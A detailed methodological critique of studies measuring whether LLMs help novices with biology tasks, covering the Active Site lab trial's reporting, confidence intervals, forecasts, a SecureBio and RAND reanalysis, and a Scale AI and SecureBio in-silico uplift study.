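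Anyone can recalculate the primary result from four successes among 77 people and five among 76. Individual records are necessary to answer other questions, such as how many people passed virus production at the original threshold or which tasks were completed by the same people. These records would also let outsiders look for copied or impossible values, as Carlisle did in medical trials.

A file with one row per participant would be enough for most purposes if it included a random code, the arm, the morning or afternoon session, attendance, and each task's measurements and dates. The team could leave out age and education, which could identify someone in a group of 153 people from one city, and could also withhold the chatbot conversations, which may contain personal details or hazardous information.

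The CONSORT 2025 item on data sharing covers where and how readers can get the data, and Hopewell and colleagues encourage authors to acknowledge what they have not done. Even one sentence in the Active Site report explaining why the data were not available would have been better than no explanation.

### "No competing interests" and industry funding

Active Site's full declaration is "The authors do not declare any competing interests." The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, and its founders include the three companies whose models were in the trial.

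These two facts don't strictly contradict each other. CONSORT separates funding from the authors' own interests, and a grant to a nonprofit is not a payment to its staff as individuals. The paper also names the funder. But item 5b covers "financial and other" interests, and several seem worth declaring. In its public summary, Active Site commits to repeating such trials and invites funders to collaborate, so the authors it employs have an interest in demand for this work. Another author works for METR, which tests models made by the same companies.

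The companies' involvement matters more. The acknowledgements thank ten employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with study design and operations. Some help was probably unavoidable, since the models ran without their usual safety classifiers. But the assurance that funders had no authority over the design covers the Frontier Model Forum, not the individual companies, and readers can't tell what the ten employees advised on. CONSORT-SPI would have required the report to describe the developers' involvement.

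These interests don't all favour the same result. A developer would generally prefer to learn that its model gives beginners no dangerous help, while an organisation that runs uplift trials gains most from a result that leaves a reason to run another trial. The early registration of the primary outcome and the blinded scoring limited anyone's ability to bias the result either way, and there is no evidence that anyone tried. A fuller declaration of interests would have let readers reach that conclusion themselves.

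### How the paper reports harms

In a trial of beginners doing laboratory work, harms include cuts, spills and exposure to chemicals. Comparing these harms between arms matters because a chatbot might give unsafe advice or warn someone in time to prevent an accident. The 2025 checklist covers how a team looked for harms and every harm in each arm.

The team describes its precautions in detail, from safety training to the choice of low-risk materials, but the number of accidents doesn't appear in the paper's methods or tables, or in Active Site's public summary. A reader therefore can't tell whether there were no accidents or whether nobody counted them.

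Even a report of zero injuries would have been informative. If none of the 77 people in the LLM arm had been hurt, the 95% upper limit on the true injury rate over eight weeks of such work would be about 3.8%. The ethics board and the biosafety committee probably expected to hear about any accident, so the team should have been able to report the number of injuries.

The closest thing to harms data is a workload questionnaire that participants completed for each task they worked on. Average frustration fell from 5.1 in both arms in the first week to 4.5 in the Internet arm and 4.1 in the LLM arm by the eighth week. This suggests that the chatbots didn't make the work more frustrating, although people who had left the study could no longer answer.

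The usual distinction between benefits and harms is also hard to apply in a security trial. If chatbots had doubled the success rate, the participants would have benefited, but the result would have been worrying for everyone else. CONSORT's items on harms concern events during the trial, which here could include dangerous answers from a model without its classifiers. Active Site recorded the conversations, so it could have reported how many its staff flagged as hazardous without revealing their contents.

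### Twenty-one of 22 steps, or 16 of 17

In the paper, the LLM arm was ahead on 21 of 22 steps. In the public summary, Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17, without listing the steps or explaining the difference.

The step definitions in the paper's supplement suggest an explanation:

| Task | Steps | Steps on which the LLM arm led |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 5 | 5 |
| Molecular cloning | 7 | 6 |
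| Virus production | 5 | 5 |
| Subtotal for the three core tasks | 17 | 16 |
| RNA quantification | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 21 |

The summary's figure matches the count for the three core tasks and directly follows the result for completing them, so Active Site almost certainly left out RNA quantification because it was not a core task. If so, both figures are correct and describe the same finding, but a reader who sees both has to work this out from a table of definitions.

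The summary's range for the uplift is more misleading. Immediately after the primary result, Active Site writes that its confidence intervals are wide and that its best estimate of the uplift is between 0.69 and 2.4 times. This is the pooled model's credible interval for completing the three core tasks (0.69 to 2.35), rounded, whereas the interval in the paper's abstract (0.74 to 2.62) is for a "typical" task. The team chose the pooled model after seeing the results, but Active Site doesn't say so in the summary. The registered analysis gave a wider range of 0.24 to 2.62. Both ranges are compatible with a substantial benefit, but the registered one is also compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by about three quarters.

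The summary also says that effects were easier to detect on individual tasks because their success rates were closer to 50%. That was true of cell culture, but the rates for cloning, virus production and RNA quantification were all below 20%. The summary calls the success criteria "pre-specified", although the team lowered the virus-production threshold after the trial ended.

CONSORT doesn't apply in full to a blog post, but many more people will read the summary than the supplement. The post could have labelled the result as post-hoc by adding one word, as the paper's abstract does for the same model.

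### Whether CONSORT improves reporting

Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review that combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 medical trials. Reports in journals that endorse CONSORT were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of the 27 checklist items it examined.

Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this can't prove cause and effect. Journals choose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that do may also have stricter editors or attract better-funded trials. The count of 25 out of 27 has the same weakness as Active Site's 21 out of 22, because all the items come from the same reports. A journal with careful editors would tend to do better on nearly all of them. Reporting has also improved over time, so simple comparisons of journals before and after endorsement are hard to interpret.

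The evidence is better for help at the writing stage. COBWEB, a randomised trial (Barnes and colleagues, 2015), tested an online writing tool that breaks CONSORT items into short reminders. People wrote more complete accounts of trial methods with the tool. Hopewell and colleagues used a similar format in an expanded version of the 2025 checklist, listing the main elements of each item as bullet points.

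Most of this evidence comes from medicine, where an editor can refuse to publish an incomplete report. A preprint about chatbots has no such editor, so nobody requires its authors to work through the expanded checklist, though they can still benefit from using it as a writing aid.

### Complete reports of weak trials

A trial can be reported completely and still be badly designed. Hopewell and colleagues write that CONSORT doesn't specify correct methods, and that readers should judge each of the investigators' decisions. For example, a team can meet the item on blinding by stating that everyone knew the assignments. The Los Alamos trial had five people in each arm, and addressing all 30 items would not have changed its sample size.

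Active Site's team reported every assumption that the sample-size item requires, but its expected success rates were far too high for two of the three core tasks, so the trial was too small. Reporting these assumptions didn't prevent the mistake, but it let readers see exactly what went wrong.

Incomplete reporting is still a reason for caution, because it may accompany biased results, and trials with inadequate methods tend to exaggerate treatment effects. The gaps in Active Site's report look more like oversights than concealment, because the team disclosed the changed thresholds and the unfavourable primary result, which it would have had much more reason to hide than a count of accidents.

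For binary outcomes, CONSORT calls for both absolute and relative effects with a measure of precision. Active Site's table of milestones includes all of these, but for the full analysis set it prints the confidence intervals for the absolute differences as fractions with a percent sign. For example, the LLM arm's lead of 10.85 percentage points on the cell-culture milestone appears with an interval of −0.04 to 0.25%, which doesn't contain the estimate. The interval should be about −4 to 25%.

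## How the Active Site result was reanalysed and used

Once people know a trial's result, many feel they expected it all along. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, taken before the results came in, lets readers check what people expected. Parry and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The typical forecaster thought LLMs would more than double the share of beginners who completed all three core tasks.

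### What the forecasts add to a null result

| | Internet arm | LLM arm |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Without these forecasts, a sceptic could have dismissed the trial by saying that everyone already knew chatbots can't teach laboratory work. The typical forecaster was clearly wrong about how beginners would do with a chatbot, but not necessarily about how they would do without one. In the Internet arm, 5 of 76 people succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 14.5% by Wilson's method, so the forecast of 12% may have been about right. In the LLM arm, 4 of 77 people succeeded, which gives an interval of 2.0% to 12.6%, well below the forecast of 27%. If the true rate had been 27%, only about one trial in a million would have produced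 four successes or fewer.

The virologists were wrong about both. They expected 30% of beginners to succeed with the web alone, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, which may explain part of the change. A small change is reasonable because the question covered laboratory accidents as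 well as deliberate attacks, and beginners' skills matter to only part of that risk.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Active Site's significance test showed that the data were compatible with no effect. They were compatible with many other effects too, and a confidence interval shows which ones. Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals for the two arms. In percentage points, it gives:

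Lower limit: −1.4 − √((5.2 − 2.0)² + (14.5 − 6.6)²) ≈ −9.9

Upper limit: −1.4 + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) ≈ +6.9

Access to LLMs may have lowered the success rate by as much as 10 percentage points or raised it by as much as 7. In his post for METR, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, gives a rise of 15 points as an example of larger uplift. That rise is outside the interval, and it equals the gap between the forecasters' two overall medians. If 15 points counts as a large effect, Active Site is fair to conclude that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

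But a rise of 6.6 points, which is inside the interval, would have doubled the Internet arm's success rate. Someone worried about how many people could make a virus might consider that serious. Whether the result is reassuring therefore depends on the smallest effect that matters, and nobody had registered that threshold. Righetti uses 15 points only as an illustration and does not derive it from any estimate of danger.

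### Registering a maximum tolerable uplift

A developer using a trial as evidence of safety needs a different kind of plan, because a null result from a small trial can make almost any model look harmless. Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works nearly as well as the standard one. They run a non-inferiority trial. They register the largest loss of benefit they would accept, and claim success only if the confidence interval rules out a greater loss.

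In an AI trial, the team would register the largest uplift it could tolerate, called the margin. If the upper limit of the interval for the estimated uplift is below the margin, the trial supports the claim of safety. If the lower limit is above the margin, the model helps too much. If the margin is inside the interval, the trial is inconclusive, and the team should have registered in advance what the developer will do in that case, such as keep its safeguards in place.

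A small sample now makes it harder for the developer to get an upper limit below the margin, because it widens the interval. The table assumes that 6.6% of people in each arm would succeed and that the team wants a 90% chance of an upper limit below the margin.

| Largest tolerable uplift | People needed per arm | Would Active Site's result have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | About 60 | Yes |
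| 10 points | About 130 | Yes |
| 5 points | About 520 | No |

The last column is only an illustration, because anyone choosing a margin today already knows that the upper limit was 6.9 percentage points. The team also has to register whether the margin is a difference or a ratio. The same result would meet a margin of 10 percentage points but would not rule out a doubling of the success rate, because the interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62.

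A margin in percentage points is easy to meet if the task is too hard. If nobody in either of Active Site's arms had completed the core tasks, the upper limit would have been 4.8 points, and the trial would have met a 5-point margin without revealing anything about the models. A third arm with a human tutor would guard against this. If people with a tutor also did no better, the trial could not have detected help from a chatbot.

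Careless work also benefits the developer, because people who ignore the chatbot, or who secretly use one in the Internet arm, make the two arms more alike and so make the model look safer. The team should therefore require both the full analysis set and the per-protocol set to meet the margin. In Active Site's trial, the upper limit is 6.9 points in the full analysis set and 8.2 in the per-protocol set.

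The margin should reflect the harm each kind of error could do. False reassurance could lead a developer to weaken the safeguards on a model that helps people make viruses. A false alarm could delay a useful product or make a chatbot refuse biologists' ordinary scientific questions. False alarms are probably more common, but they are much easier to correct.

Forecasts can give a rough idea of the stakes. When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a 2026 repeat in which 25% of the LLM arm and 5% of the Internet arm succeeded, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points would mean 400 expected deaths in a single year. A team could choose its margin by working backwards from the increase in risk it would accept. These forecasts are opinions, though, and they vary widely. In the first survey, the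 middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%.

With the sample sizes in the table, a model whose true uplift equals the margin has about a 2.5% chance of passing. Once a team has settled on a margin, it could reduce this risk of false reassurance to 1% with only about a quarter more participants. Halving the margin would take four times the original number.

The right margin also depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision. In his METR post, Righetti points out that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts if a later trial finds a problem. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall every copy, so such a release needs a stricter margin.

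### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a new analysis of records from the LLM arm. The paper describes two readings of the null result. Some people thought the result confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how gained only from hands-on practice. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

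Rodriguez and colleagues looked first at the part of the cloning task that people did on a computer. Participants had to assemble two plasmids (small loops of DNA) from a bank of 17 fragments. Before starting in the laboratory, they had to work out which fragments fitted together and which assembly method to use. This planning required no manual skill, so a good model should have helped with it.

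In the LLM arm, 60 of the 77 people requested materials. Many requested several fragments at once, and the original analysis counted a request as correct if the right fragments were among them. By that standard, 56 people requested the correct materials. Only 12 went on to make both plasmids, which made it seem that most of the failures happened at the bench.

Rodriguez and colleagues instead used the participants' laboratory notebooks to check which fragments each person used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people, including the four whom the original analysis had counted as wrong, had used the wrong fragments, and another four had used the right fragments with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked. The 12 successes are 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the bench work may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared.

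The correction is convincing, because what people put in a tube is better evidence of their choice than what they ordered. The 41% figure is less reliable. It comes from only 29 people, and its 95% interval runs from 26% to 59%. Counting only the last attempt could also distort it in either direction. Someone who used the right fragments, made a mistake at the bench and then tried different fragments counts as having chosen wrongly. The count of correct choices also includes anyone who found the right fragments in the final week, when there was little time left to practise. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway.

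A more serious limitation is that they recoded only one arm. In the Internet arm, 14 of 76 people completed the cloning task without a chatbot. If their notebooks contain just as many wrong fragments, the models' advice was no worse than what people found on the web. If they contain fewer, the chatbots misled people who would otherwise have chosen correctly. Either could be true, and the trial's null result concerns the difference between the arms. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often recommended the wrong materials, so the main new finding is how many people used those materials.

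Better advice on fragments would probably not have changed the primary outcome either. Only 14 people in the LLM arm succeeded at virus production, and four of them also completed cloning. If the other ten each had a 41% chance of completing cloning, about four more would have done so, bringing the number who finished all three core tasks to eight. The LLM arm needed 13 for a significant result. Those ten were probably more capable than average, but even with an 80% chance each, the expected total would have been only 12.

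Rodriguez and colleagues also tested models from 2026. They report that these models avoid several of the important mistakes that the 2025 models made, and handle poorly written prompts much better. The 2025 models' weaker handling of such prompts would help explain a puzzle in the original trial. Active Site chose its models partly for their high scores on cloning benchmarks, but experts write benchmark questions, and beginners may leave out information that the model needs.

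Rodriguez and colleagues suggest, based on these tests, that future trials with newer models could find more uplift. That is plausible, but it infers how well a person will work from how well a model answers, and the trial called that kind of inference into question. Questions that an older model got wrong also tend to make newer models look better than they are. Only a trial with people can show how much the improvement matters in a laboratory.

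There is no sign that anyone registered a plan for the reanalysis. The researchers knew the trial's result when they chose which step to examine, and they chose it partly because they expected LLMs to do well there. SecureBio also developed the troubleshooting test on which o3 beat 94% of virology experts, so it has some interest in showing that such tests are meaningful. Two of the four reanalysts were connected to the original trial, since Hong and colleagues thank Jon Sanders for help with design and operations and Nelly Mak for comments on the manuscript. These points don't show that the count of 29 is wrong, but other people should repeat it. They could register the coding rule first and apply it to the notebooks from both arms without knowing who had a chatbot or who succeeded.

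The reanalysis was possible because Active Site had kept the notebooks and chat transcripts, outside researchers could use them, and the paper made a specific claim they could check. But Hong and colleagues don't list the notebooks or transcripts as publicly available, so a researcher without special access could not have found the coding problem. Publishing the notebooks with names removed would have let anyone look for it.

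The post also identifies the correct fragments. A team that repeats the trial will need a new set, because participants in either arm could otherwise find the answer with a search.

### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some critics object that novices are the wrong group to test. Experts know which questions to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before beginners do. By the time a beginner can make a virus with a chatbot, people with partial training may have had dangerous help for years. Past attackers also often had some training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme included people with graduate degrees, and the anthrax letters of 2001 were probably the work of a senior US biodefence researcher.

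The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass killing if they could. Among 300 million Americans that is 300 people, but among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology it is only 0.2. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, each malicious expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each malicious novice. That may be realistic, since an expert would need a 15% chance if a novice had a 1 in 10,000 chance. The calculation assumes that malice is equally common in both groups and leaves out the many people in between.

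People who are just short of succeeding, such as biology graduates who have never grown a virus, may matter most. Uplift should be largest for them, because it is small for someone who could do the work anyway and for someone who would fail even with good advice. This is a good reason to add trials with more experienced people, and Active Site itself suggests studying PhD students. It is a weaker reason to stop studying novices, because their success would show that the danger had become widespread.

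Trials with experts are harder to design, because a new graduate and a professor with 20 years of experience differ far more than two beginners do. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with an LLM and a similar task without one, in random order, and so serves as their own comparison. But experts who use the LLM first may carry what they learned into the second task, which would make the LLM look less useful. The team would also need evidence that the two tasks were equally difficult, and should register which task each expert will do with the LLM.

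Righetti agrees that the Active Site trial covers only one kind of threat, and wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes another case that remains largely unstudied, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and has trained staff or laboratory robots carry it out. Mistakes in the AI's design would then matter more, and the novice's lack of bench skill would hardly matter.

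### Cost, timing and use in decisions

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench. He argues that the scarcest resource is skilled people, since four of them worked on the trial for more than a year. At the same average cost, a trial with the 1,040 people needed to test a 5-point margin would cost about $13 million, though the real figure should be lower because most of the costs were fixed.

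Righetti adds that once a team has recruited participants, it is easy to give them another model. That is true if the aim is to measure the models' combined effect. Measuring the effect of one model would require a separate arm with enough people to give a useful answer.

Timing is a bigger problem than money. Righetti writes that companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four new frontier models appeared during the trial. He therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the benchmarks companies use for each release are still a good guide.

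Twice-yearly trials would need much faster reporting. Active Site's paper came out nearly eight months after its first laboratory session, so on the same schedule each trial would begin before the previous trial's results were available. A team could save time by reusing a registered plan and tested code. It would also need a rule for interpreting the series as a whole, because ten trials over five years, each with a one-sided test at 5%, would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive even if LLMs made no difference.

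Active Site describes its 2025 results as a baseline for future comparisons. They are useful for planning, but every new trial needs its own Internet arm. Five successes among 76 people give only a rough estimate of what beginners can do without AI, and later recruits, staff and websites will differ. If a team compared people using 2027 models with the 2025 Internet arm, it could mistake the effects of any of these differences for uplift.

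Active Site published its result in February 2026, too late to influence some important decisions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to make biological weapons. The article says benchmark results influenced the companies, and presents the trial as evidence that models "still have some way to go" as laboratory assistants. It quotes Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, who said the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

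The trial would be a poor justification for relaxing those precautions. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk, or of what people could do with extra tools built on top of an LLM. The team registered no margin, and companies have since replaced the models it tested. Righetti advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and to consider in advance which results would make them act. A company could register those results alongside the trial, so that it could not raise the threshold for acting after an unwelcome finding.

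In their November 2026 post, Rodriguez and colleagues still describe trials with more advanced models as yet to come. Active Site has committed to repeating its study. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7% of the LLM arm to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. A 7% rate would be almost no uplift over the Internet arm's 6.6% in 2025, whereas the reanalysis suggests that newer models could help considerably more. A repeat of the same size could confirm a large effect, but it would be too small to reliably distinguish a 7% success rate from an 11% one.

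## The Scale AI and SecureBio study of computer-based biology tasks

Eight days after Active Site released its null result, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported that LLMs made novices far more accurate on biology questions. Their paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the web. Participants worked on a computer ("in silico") and did no laboratory work. Most of the team came from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and from SecureBio.

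### Two groups under different rules

The study had 57 participants. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months for $28 an hour. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer coding and design tasks for $50 an hour. Zhang and colleagues classed them all as biology novices based on their self-reported backgrounds, although one participant's notes mention past work in a wet lab. Some participants had experience testing LLMs or writing prompts, so they may have used chatbots better than most beginners would.

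Each of the ten participants alternated between tasks with LLMs and tasks without them. A shared spreadsheet gave their starting condition, and they took their next task from whichever benchmark had the fewest completed tasks. Because everyone worked in both conditions, as in a crossover trial, one unusually able participant can't tilt the result towards either condition. But because the conditions alternated instead of being randomised for each task, participants always knew which came next. Anyone who could see the questions before choosing could have saved the hard ones for a turn with an LLM. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether this was possible. Participants could also have used what they learned from an LLM in later tasks without one.

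Each of the 47 programmers was supposed to work in one condition. The team assigned the conditions at random but doesn't describe how. The title of *From Protocol to Pipette* describes both this study and Active Site's trial as RCTs, but in this study only the programmers' part fits the definition.

Participants in the LLM condition could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, though only 11% of participants used it. Time limits ran from 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for a virology design task. Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best guess and their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they thought they had made no progress since the last checkpoint.

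The questions came from eight benchmarks covering laboratory troubleshooting, research skills and biological coding. On three of the benchmarks, an answer was correct only if the participant selected every true statement and no false ones. With five statements, random guessing succeeds about 3% of the time.

### How large the uplift was

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that novices with LLMs were "4.16× more accurate" than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). In their results, they call this interval an odds-ratio interval and report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. If 4.16 is an odds ratio, a starting accuracy of 5% gives:

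0.05 / 0.95 × 4.16 ≈ 0.219

0.219 / 1.219 ≈ 0.18

Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.6, not 4.16. The same conversion gives an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which is still a large effect.

LLM users did better than people with only the web on seven of the eight benchmarks. They scored 27.7% against 5.1% on virology troubleshooting, and 41.3% against 10.4% on a test about handling human pathogens. The widest gap was on a coding task, at 77.8% against 16.7%. Each coding task had 15 people, so those scores could mean seven successes among nine people and one among six, which makes this gap much less certain than it looks.

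The exception was the 13-hour virology task, where people with only the web scored 58.2% and LLM users scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LLMs didn't help because the team had given every participant the key research paper. That is plausible, since LLMs are good at finding the right source, but it is an explanation after the fact. A team could test it by giving the paper to a random half of each condition.

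### Experts and LLMs working alone

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the benchmarks. Novices with LLMs outscored the experts on three, including virology troubleshooting (27.7% to 22.2%) and human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%). The experts scored higher on molecular biology techniques (32.5% to 25.3%).

The comparison between experts and novices was unequal. The experts could use the web but not LLMs, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90. The novices answered only 60 of the troubleshooting questions, and the full test has 322, according to Hindustan Times. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the experts' score covers the same 60. Scale AI opens its summary by claiming that years of studying biology "can, in some cases, be approximated in hours with an LLM". The comparison supports only the narrower claim that novices with LLMs and more time can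 match experts at answering some kinds of question.

LLMs often did better alone than novices did using them. On molecular biology techniques, the LLMs scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, they scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. One likely reason is that novices can't always recognise a correct answer. About half of the LLM users expressed doubt about which model to believe.

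Novices with LLMs beat the best LLM by 27.8% to 21.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many fields. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence that working back and forth with a model can improve on the model's answers alone. However, the study used only 18 questions from the test, and five correct answers would give 27.8%. The team also stopped collecting data for this test early because a few participants had found questions from it online.

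### Registration, repeated answers and missing data

Zhang and colleagues don't mention a registry entry, a statistical analysis plan or a power calculation. These may have existed, but readers can't tell whether the team chose its headline measure before seeing the results. One useful precaution was that the researchers who collected the data saw no results until they had finished, and they had the correct answers only to the two public benchmarks.

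Ten people answered 206 written questions, with one or two people per question. It isn't clear whether "one or two" applies to each condition or to both together, so the ten gave either about 400 answers or about 800. Because one person's answers tend to be alike, these provide much less information than single answers from 400 or 800 different people would. Alternating the conditions cancels out differences in general ability, but not differences in how much each person gains from an LLM. If that gain had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across people, the standard error of the average gain would be at least 10 / √10 ≈ 3.2 points, however many questions the ten people answered.

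For participants' written notes, Zhang and colleagues describe statistical models that allow for repeated responses by one person and can let the effect of LLMs vary between people. They say they adjusted the 4.16 estimate for "variability", but not whether it came from a similar model. They corrected the analysis of the notes for multiple comparisons, but describe no such correction for accuracy.

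The finding about safeguards comes from these notes. An LLM read them and, in 89.6% of cases, found no mention of difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models. Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty", but someone who met a refusal might not have written about it. The percentages in this part of the analysis fit a total of 77 in the LLM condition, although the whole study had 57 participants. The team probably counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each benchmark.

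Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people dropped out or how they scored unfinished tasks. They could have used the last half-hourly guess, counted the task as wrong or left it out. Leaving out unfinished tasks would favour whichever condition had more of them.

The ban on AI in the web-only condition relied largely on trust. Participants had to avoid Google's AI summaries by using its "Web" tab. The study's platform logged every use of the models it hosted, but couldn't detect a chatbot on another website. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that most of the people answering written questions had little reason to cheat because they earned an hourly wage with no bonus. Cheating would have narrowed the gap between the web-only and AI conditions, so it couldn't explain the uplift.

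### Why the laboratory result was different

The difference in registration does little to explain the difference in results. Active Site would have had four completions against five with or without registration. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, even 60 independent answers per condition on virology troubleshooting would give a p-value of about 0.001, and the LLM users also scored higher on most other benchmarks. Selective analysis could have exaggerated the uplift but is unlikely to have created it. The method of analysis also explains little, since even Active Site's post-hoc pooled estimate was only about 1.4, far below 3.6.

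Better models can't explain the difference either. The two studies used many of the same models, and Active Site added newer models and ran them without safety classifiers, which should have increased uplift in the laboratory.

The tasks were very different from laboratory work, though. A benchmark question includes most of the facts that a model needs, and often a list of possible answers. Participants could paste the question into a chatbot, and about 80% of those with LLMs asked directly for an answer at least once. In the laboratory, a beginner whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, work out which details matter, describe them, and carry out the advice by hand. Manual skill was one obstacle, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models also gave wrong advice about a step done entirely on a computer.

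Active Site's participants also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts. An LLM that saves ten hours of searching could make a large difference on a 90-minute question without changing the final result of a 156-hour trial. The cell culture task partly fits this explanation, because the LLM arm succeeded sooner. But in the benchmark sessions, the scores of people without LLMs barely rose between checkpoints, so a few extra hours probably wouldn't have been enough for them to catch up with the people who had LLMs.

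In Active Site's Internet arm, 55% of people succeeded at cell culture without AI, so no assistant could have multiplied that rate by more than 1.8. But this ceiling can't explain the result for the primary outcome, where the Internet arm's 6.6% success rate was close to the 5% accuracy of the novices without LLMs. If LLMs had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, about 23% of the LLM arm would have succeeded, but the upper limit of that arm's confidence interval was 12.6%. The LLMs therefore helped less with the laboratory sequence than with the questions, even when both effects are put on the same scale.

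### The same help measured in different ways

Suppose an LLM raises a beginner's chance of choosing the right method for a procedure from 10% to 40% on each attempt, but doesn't improve their manual skill. Suppose too that attempts are independent, that people can tell when an attempt has failed, and that 20% of people in each arm can do the manual work.

| What the study counts | Without LLM | With LLM | Ratio |
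|---|---|---|---|
| Right method on a single question | 10% | 40% | 4.0 |
| Right method at least once in ten attempts | 65% | 99% | 1.5 |
| Right method within ten attempts, and the manual work done correctly | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Three right methods in a row, with one attempt at each | 0.1% | 6.4% | 64 |

A benchmark would show a fourfold gain and a laboratory trial with ten attempts would show a 1.5-fold gain, even though both measured the same LLM correctly. The gain would be smaller in the trial because most people without an LLM would also find the right method eventually. With Active Site's sample size, about 10 people would succeed without the LLM and 15 with it, and the trial would have less than a one-in-three chance of a significant result.

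The last row shows that requiring a sequence of steps can also increase the ratio. If people must make three choices correctly the first time, the LLM multiplies their success rate by 64, although more than 90% of those using it still fail. Researchers therefore can't convert a benchmark ratio into a laboratory one unless they know how many steps the work has, how often people can retry them and how much depends on manual skill.

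A future trial could measure both outcomes in the same people. The team would register a short set of questions about the laboratory tasks, and participants would answer them before starting work, using the tools of their assigned arm. The team could then check whether the people who answered correctly also finished the tasks. Since the questions might reveal which steps matter, the team should give them to only a random half of each arm.
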